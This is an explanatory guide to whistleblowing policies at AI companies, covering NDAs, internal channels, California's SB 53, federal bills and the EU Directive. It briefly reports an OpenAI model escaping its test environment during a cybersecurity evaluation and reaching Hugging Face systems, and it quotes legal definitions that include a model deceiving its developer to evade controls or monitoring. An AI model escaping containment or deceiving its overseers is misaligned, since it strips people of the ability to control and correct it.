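# How to evaluate an AI company's whistleblowing policy, and how insiders decide whom to tell

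## Reporting policies and silence clauses at AI companies

A whistleblowing policy, or reporting policy, is a company's written rules on how people may report misconduct or danger, who handles a report, and how the company protects the person who made it. A full policy lists the people it protects (its personal scope) and the concerns it covers (its material scope). It names the internal channels, which are the routes for reporting within the company, such as a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or the board. It also promises no retaliation, which is any harm done to a worker because of a report, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings.

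The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all say they have whistleblowing policies. Their staff also sign contracts that limit what they may say, so anyone judging a policy has to read the contracts too.

Two contract terms matter most. A confidentiality agreement (often called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA) forbids sharing the company's non-public information, so an engineer who gives a reporter an unpublished test result breaks it. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. A former engineer who signed one breaks it by arguing that the company neglects safety, even if she uses only published facts.

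Confidentiality covers more than trade secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company, including internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive edge. An employee can complain that managers cut a safety test short without revealing a trade secret, but an ordinary NDA would still cover the complaint unless the contract has a carve-out, a sentence that exempts certain disclosures.

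One document can contain both restrictions. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just left Google DeepMind, posted a lifetime ban on criticism that he had found in a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

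Most US staff also work under at-will employment, in which an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. This weakens the promises in a reporting policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. At-will disclaimers, standard at US technology companies, usually leave management full discretion. A worker dismissed after reporting a concern may therefore have to rely on a statute, whatever the policy promised.

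### Four kinds of recipient

A worker with a concern can tell the company through an internal channel, or tell a public authority, a private third party or the public. Public authorities include financial regulators, labour agencies and state attorneys general. A private third party is a recipient who is neither the employer nor a public authority, and could be a journalist, a safety nonprofit or an outside evaluator that a company lets test its models. Telling the public means speaking openly, in a post, an interview or a signed letter. A worker who gives information to a journalist has disclosed it to a private third party, even if no story appears.

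Whom an insider tells affects both their legal protection and their risk. Private third parties are a difficult case at AI companies because some staff talk to them as part of the job. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator, according to Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by AIWI's founder and two co-authors. Balesni reports being told that he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.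 The researchers dispute this. OpenAI has kept its evidence private, so outsiders cannot tell who is right, but both sides are arguing over where authorised contact with an evaluator ends.

### Why AI is a hard case

Insiders see the risks first because a developer trains and tests a model for months before release and may use it internally in the meantime. A dangerous ability can therefore appear when only employees can notice it. Outsiders often learn of problems late, if at all.

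Many of the risks also break no law, while whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report violations. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether US law would have protected them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers some safety disclosures, but only above a catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

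Staff at AI companies can put their equity at risk by speaking out, and that equity can be worth more than years of salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after the press covered its exit agreements. Current staff face a similar but less visible pressure, since they can lose unvested stock if they are dismissed.

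An employee who reports tax fraud can hand over invoices, but one who reports a dangerous model may have to explain how the company trained it or how it behaved in testing, which may be a trade secret. OpenAI (2026) allows staff to raise concerns, but its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The company cites the importance of its technology to US national security. This rule is easy to apply to a complaint about harassment but hard to apply to one about a model, because the evidence may itself be a trade secret.

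### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees raised these problems with their industry in a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

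The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet confidentiality agreements let employees complain only to the companies that may be at fault. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

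1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise risk concerns with the same recipients and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
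4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last commitment is the most demanding, but the signatories accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Where none exists, they hold that staff should remain free to go to the public. Much therefore depends on what counts as "adequate", and the letter does not specify who decides. A company will tend to consider its own hotline adequate. Saunders, who signed the letter, explains that the principles should let people resolve concerns without having to trust the company to handle them alone, which suggests that a purely internal hotline would not be adequate.

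### Who has published a policy

Outsiders cannot evaluate a whistleblowing policy they cannot read. In July 2025, AIWI launched "Publish Your Policies", a campaign for AI companies to make theirs public. It has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal scholars and academics. AIWI, formerly called OAISIS, was founded in 2024 and operates under the German organisation Whistleblower-Netzwerk. It also assesses companies' policies and has discussed its assessments with OpenAI's leadership. Much of the public evidence on these policies comes from AIWI, so its advocacy is worth bearing in mind.

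AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, grades openness in levels. At Level 0, a company states that it has a policy, gives a contact address and makes a general promise against retaliation. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including its scope, channels, investigation procedures and the reporter's rights to report outside the company. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs: the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of reporters who later left, and staff survey results on trust. AIWI asks for Level 1 as a minimum. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show retaliation against its reporters. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

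OpenAI was the first frontier developer to reach Level 1. It published a three-page policy in October 2024, some months after the dispute over its exit agreements, and announced a thirteen-page revision on 12 January 2026. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules for handling severe risks from its models. Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. The log that Anthropic (2023) has kept since the RSP's first version records a revision that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company released the revision internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March.

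When AIWI last took stock, on 27 January 2026, it listed three other large developers, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as yet to publish their policies. A month earlier it had put the French company Mistral in the same group, which covers companies that have published nothing or only fragments. AIWI's campaign page does not rate Microsoft. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy existed but was not public. In December 2025 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, praised Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy, as Fortune (2025) reported. AIWI still counted that policy as unpublished, since a company can describe a policy at length without publishing its text.

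Lists of AI companies' whistleblowing policies go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had no public policy, and Anthropic published one within weeks. An evaluator should check the company's own site for a newer document before relying on such a list.

### Who reads a policy, and what for

A job applicant can compare employers before signing, and mainly needs to know whether a company's protections are binding and whether the employment contract removes them. An employee with a concern wants to know who will read the report, whether that person could identify its author, how soon to expect an answer and where to appeal. Employees may also prefer to read the policy without anyone noticing. In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and one respondent to its anonymous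 survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, so these findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Board members worry that a complaint about a senior executive will never get past that executive. Regulators compare the policy with the company's legal duties and look for workers or risks that neither the law nor the policy covers. Journalists look for public promises they can compare with the company's later conduct, such as a dismissal. Investors care because suppressed problems can become lawsuits. Trillium Asset Management, a Google shareholder, has called on the company to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed.

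### The case for reporting inside first, and the companies' lobbying

Companies want employees to raise concerns internally first. OpenAI's current policy states a preference for "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible", with formal reports as the next step. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains the reasoning. A working internal channel lets a company fix problems early, keeps staff more satisfied and makes them less likely to take documents elsewhere. Executives also fear that broad protection for outside disclosure would make their companies unmanageable, or would let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

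A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which AIWI cites, linked more reports with fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The link may not be causal, since well-run companies may simply attract more reports. Most whistleblowers first try to address the problem within their organisation. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, according to the commission's 2021 report. AIWI found the same in all six AI cases it examined in which the whistleblower's identity is known.

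However, those six people all later went outside the company, and the internal step can be the dangerous one. According to AIWI, 95% of SEC-documented retaliation cases involve people who first reported internally. This does not mean that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation. A high share is to be expected, because most people report internally first and an employer can punish only a report it knows about. The figure still weakens any claim that internal reporting is the safe route, and the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid it, especially where company lawyers handle the reports.

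Companies that ask staff to raise concerns internally first have also tried to limit legal protection for reporting elsewhere. The Information reported in early 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Companies' positions on particular bills have been more mixed. AI companies broadly opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, though xAI and Anthropic eventually backed it, and Anthropic criticised the whistleblowing provisions in its letter of support. No individual AI company openly opposed SB 53 the following year, and Anthropic endorsed it, while trade groups such as the Consumer Technology Association argued against it. Transformer notes that by then SB 53 defined "employee" more narrowly than SB 1047 and set a higher bar for the information it protects.

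The trade-secret argument is strongest against disclosure to journalists or the public. It is weaker against reports to a regulator, which can receive a document without publishing it, and weaker still against releasing the reporting policy itself, which describes procedures, not technology. One AI company, which AIWI has declined to name, nevertheless responded to the campaign to publish such policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

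## What the law protects, and whom a worker may tell

Whether the law helps a dismissed worker depends on what the worker reported and to whom. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish a worker for making. In the United States, it is usually a report of a breach of law, made to the employer or a public authority. Very few US statutes cover reports to journalists, nonprofits or the public.

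California's rules matter most in this industry because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The rules cover employees whose contracts fall under California law, so a colleague in New York or Paris has different rights.

### Telling the company

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry. It covers reports of violations of any federal, state or local law, made either to a government agency or inside the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports. An internal report is protected only if it goes to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the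 company broke the law, so someone who is honestly and reasonably mistaken is still protected.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect contractors, or employees who report dangers that break no law. Both gaps matter at AI companies, which often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was meant to close the second gap.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. That list is probably out of date, because companies have trained newer models since then.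 Developers do not always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

The law's protection for reports of danger extends only to a "covered employee". The definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

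- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes injury, death or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

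It is unclear how many people this covers. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading includes only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI leans towards the broad reading and expects most staff whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide. A product engineer who notices a danger by chance has a much weaker claim to protection.

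Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. If a human hacker directs the model, the attack falls outside the definition however many people it harms. So do dangers from information already available in similar form elsewhere.

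The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths spread over several incidents might not either. It also says that the risks of new AI systems are hard to quantify, so the threshold may discourage people who cannot tell whether a risk meets it. A covered employee does not have to prove the figures, though, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a risk that meets the threshold.

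SB 53 also regulates the internal channel. A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable process for covered employees to report anonymously, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. In practice this requires a tool that lets the two sides exchange messages while hiding the reporter's identity. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report. Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice that stays on display and reaches new and remote staff, or through a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges.

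SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but it bans retaliation against them only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly grounded worry may therefore have no claim under the law if the company identifies and punishes them. The law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who sent a report, which is easier when few people have access to the channel. It also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company might put its own legal department in charge.

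Critics blame some of these limits on late amendments to the bill, which narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards they had wanted, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition of "covered employee" as unusually narrow and argues that the law lacks a proper set of remedies. The first criticism is well founded, but the second is only partly fair, because SB 53 gives workers some useful advantages in court.

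A worker who sues must show that retaliation for the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether letting it continue would deter other staff from reporting. An appeal does not suspend that order. A worker who wins may also recover legal fees. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is little for a company with revenue above $500 million, so any deterrent effect has to come mainly from lawsuits.

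The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this may help staff at listed companies with AI products. For example, an employee of Google's parent company might report that the company had told shareholders about safety tests it never ran. A worker who suffers retaliation has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and can win reinstatement and back pay.

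Courts and officials at first read Sarbanes-Oxley narrowly. The Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's formal employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Courts could also read SB 53 narrowly, since none has yet settled its key definition.

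The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay and the right to go straight to federal court. It also covers securities violations at companies that are not listed. But its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he had reported them to the SEC. An employee who follows a company's advice to raise a financial concern internally first therefore lacks this protection until they also report to the SEC.

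In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that acknowledgement, tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do. SB 53 requires more frequent, monthly updates, but only for covered employees of large developers. The Directive also protects former staff, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. SB 53 does not cover family members, which matters at AI companies because spouses often work in the same industry.

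### Telling a public authority

A California employee who suspects a breach of law can report it to any government or law enforcement agency. SB 53 expanded what employees can report by placing new legal duties on AI developers. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a set of rules like Anthropic's RSP. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

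Section 1102.5 therefore protects any California employee, covered or not, who reports that a company has broken its own published safety framework. Before SB 53, a broken framework was often only a broken promise. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that a large developer can now pay up to $1 million for each violation. For many employees this matters more than the rules on catastrophic risk, since it is easier to show that a company skipped a test it had publicly promised than to show that more than 50 people could die.

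A worker who reports a danger that breaks no law has fewer authorities to choose from. SB 53 protects a covered employee who informs California's attorney general or "a federal authority". The law does not define that phrase, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress. SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send it their incident reports. It is also unclear who could act on a protected report, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established that it is responsible for such risks.

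New York and Illinois protect workers who report dangers, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws mostly cover only breaches of law, with New York as the one exception, but Illinois is an exception too. The Illinois Whistleblower Act, quoted by Bullock and Arnold, requires only a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's Labor Law uses a similar test and also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Neither state requires a catastrophe, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough in New York. Workers in New York must make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before they go to a public body, except in some cases, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public.

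Both states also have laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Employees can report a breach of either law under the general whistleblower statutes, as they could a breach of any other law.

At the federal level, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protect reports to the authorities about fraud and securities violations. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede such reports to the commission. A separate statute protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who report certain concerns, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It may cover AI companies that sell to the government, but it is uncertain how far it reaches when the danger is unrelated to the federal contract. It is also a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison,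 to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues note that this prohibition does not apply to reports to Congress.

Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives employees and contractors immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing under seal. An employee who sends the attorney general test results about a dangerous but lawful model may meet SB 53's conditions and still fall outside this immunity.

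In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A worker can report to a public authority without telling the employer first, and the authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and respond within three months, or six if it can justify the delay. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has its own online tool for whistleblowers. Under the Directive, once a worker shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had other, justified grounds.

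Like section 1102.5, the Directive covers breaches rather than every danger, but it defines a breach more broadly, to include acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules. It also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks with wide effects. A worker who believes a company is about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can therefore often describe this as a likely breach, while in California the same worker might have nothing unlawful to report.

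Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have also promised not to retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if those people have reasonable grounds to think it true. The worker does not have to identify a breach. Signatories also commit to informing workers about their whistleblower policies every year. Meta declined to sign. The promise does not clearly give a dismissed worker the right to sue, because it was made to a regulator, but an evaluator can check whether a signatory's own policy repeats it.

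### Telling a private third party

US whistleblower law rarely protects an employee who takes a concern to a private third party, such as a journalist, a safety nonprofit or an outside evaluator. None of the retaliation laws described above gives general protection for this. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 list the recipients they cover, and private third parties are not among them. Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC. An employee who shares confidential information with a safety organisation therefore depends on the company's permission. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that a disagreement over such sharing led to OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

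Lawyers are the main exception. The trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, and communication with one's own lawyer is normally privileged. The National Labor Relations Act provides a narrower exception by protecting employees below the rank of supervisor who act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to the press. But a warning about what a model might do to the public will seldom count as a complaint about working conditions.

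Third-party evaluators may need protection too. Some test unreleased models under an agreement between their organisation and the developer, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Gitau and colleagues describe what such a researcher might see, including a company that reports only its favourable results or sets up a test so that it understates a model's abilities. The evaluator's own employer may support them, but SB 53 does not protect them if the developer responds to their concerns by cutting off access or ending the partnership.

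The EU Directive has no separate category for disclosures to private third parties. It protects public disclosures, meaning those that put information in the public domain, under the conditions set out below. It also leaves in place national laws that protect people who speak directly to the press. A confidential conversation with an outside evaluator does not clearly fit either case, so a worker in the EU should not assume that the Directive covers it.

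### Telling the public

No US law gives private-sector employees general protection for making a safety warning public. The First Amendment offers little help because it restrains the government, not private employers. SB 53 does not list the public among the recipients of protected disclosures, and it makes no exception for imminent danger or other emergencies. Tech Policy Press describes the law as protecting covered employees who "warn the public", but an employee who relied on that description and posted a warning online could lose their job without any claim under SB 53.

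EU law does protect public disclosure, under conditions. A worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. In addition, one of the following must apply:

- The worker reported to a public authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
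- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

A worker who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, as long as they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Contracts cannot take these rights away. The condition about imminent danger could matter a lot for AI, because a company may release a model within days and cannot recall it once it has published the weights. It is unclear how courts will apply that condition to a risk that experts dispute.

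### The legal floor by recipient

The table shows the main protections in force in December 2026. "Danger" means a danger that breaks no law.

| Recipient | Report of a breach of law | Report of a danger | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | California section 1102.5 (any employee); Sarbanes-Oxley (fraud at listed companies); EU Directive (including breaches of the AI Act) | SB 53 (covered employees, catastrophic risk only); general laws of New York and Illinois | Reinstatement, back pay and damages; under SB 53 also legal fees and fast court orders; in the EU the employer bears the burden of proof |
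| A public authority | The same laws, plus Dodd-Frank for reports to the SEC | The same state laws, with SB 53 limited to the attorney general and federal authorities; possibly the federal contractor law | As above; double back pay under Dodd-Frank; immunity from trade-secret claims for confidential reports of suspected violations |
| A private third party | No general protection in the US; trade-secret immunity for confidential disclosures to a lawyer; in the EU, the conditions for public disclosure or national press laws | No general protection in the US | Rarely any in the US |
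| The public | None in the US for private-sector staff; EU Directive if its conditions apply | None in the US; in the EU, only if the danger also amounts to a breach or likely breach | In the EU, protection from retaliation and from liability for breaking confidentiality |

### An engineer who believes a lawful release is dangerous

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco believes that a model due for release next week would give amateurs expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company has run the tests its framework requires, reported the results accurately and judged the risk acceptable, and as far as she knows, it has broken no law.

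She first tells her manager. If her job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53 protects her, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial and could reach the law's threshold. She can also use the anonymous channel, but the company's first update may not arrive until after the release. If she builds the user interface and came across the test results by accident, she probably has no protection under SB 53. Section 1102.5 does not help her either, because she is not reporting a breach of law. In New York or Illinois, her report to the manager would not have to involve a breach of law to be protected.

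She may decide to inform California's attorney general. SB 53 protects this report on the same terms, and the company cannot enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making it. Attaching confidential evaluation results is riskier. If they contain trade secrets, the federal immunity may not cover her, because she does not suspect a violation of law. She should therefore speak to a lawyer before sending them, and she can usually describe her concern to the lawyer in confidence. Even if she reports, the attorney general may have no power to delay a lawful release.

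Her position would change if she found a breach. For example, if the company told the public that it had tested the final version of the model when it had tested only an earlier one, that could be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If it was, section 1102.5 would protect her whatever her job. So it is worth comparing the release line by line with the company's published framework and statements before she decides that it is lawful.

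If she instead shares the results with an outside evaluator or a journalist, or posts them publicly, no US whistleblower statute is likely to protect her. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, even if her warning later proves correct.

An engineer with the same concern and a French contract would have more options. She could argue that the company was about to breach its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks, and report this to the AI Office without telling her employer first. With the release only a week away, she could not wait three months for an answer, so she might go public, arguing that the danger was imminent. She would need reasonable grounds to believe both that a breach was very likely and that it might endanger the public, and the company's test results would be central to any dispute.

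Protection can depend on the type of danger as much as on the recipient or country. If the San Francisco engineer feared that criminals would direct the model to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, rather than use it to make a biological weapon, SB 53 would not protect even a member of the safety team, because it covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

### What Congress may change

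The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could allow someone to steal advanced AI technology, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

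The "substantial and specific danger" test comes from the law that protects federal civil servants, and courts have interpreted it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. Under the bill, the engineer in San Francisco could report her concern whatever her job, without having to estimate likely deaths. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the bill's most important feature because it closes a gap in protection for people who report dangers that involve no violation of law. The bill protects reports to supervisors and colleagues with power to act, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, nonprofits or evaluators, so it would not change the US position on private third parties.

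A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but see a serious flaw in the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for civil servants has no similar wording. A worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The engineer's employer, for example, could say that it had run every test it had promised. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law, and to protect outside evaluators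 with access to unreleased systems and public disclosure where other reports have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue and explicit protection for equity.

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, where 22 groups urged the chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covers them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November,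 according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still discussing what to put in the final defence bill at the start of December, so the amendment gives workers no rights yet. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

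Congress could also weaken the state protections. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a House package that began in June 2026 as the draft Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Even if the state whistleblower statutes survived, they would protect employees in fewer cases, because they cover reports of violations and there would be fewer state rules to violate. By late November, Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the package, was reworking its frontier safety part to override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

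## The criteria for judging a reporting policy

Often no statute protects a worker who reports a danger that involves no lawbreaking, so the company's own policy may be her only protection. An evaluator has to judge whether that policy would help her or only sounds helpful. Most of the criteria come from three sets of standards.

### Where the criteria come from

In 2021 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 37002, a set of guidelines for running a whistleblowing system in any kind of organisation. The guidelines are based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection, according to *International whistleblowing management system published* (2021), an announcement from BSI, the UK's national standards body.

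Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has published more detailed criteria. *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022) sets out its 20 principles, which meet the minimum in ISO 37002 and the EU Whistleblower Directive and in several places go further. *Systèmes d'alerte interne* (Terracol, 2024) turns them into an assessment framework of 130 questions under eight headings. Users answer "yes", "no" or "partly". They may answer "yes" only if every part of the question is met, and an informal practice with no written rule counts as "partly". The framework has no scores or weights, and Terracol warns that a topic may still need work even if most of its answers are "yes".

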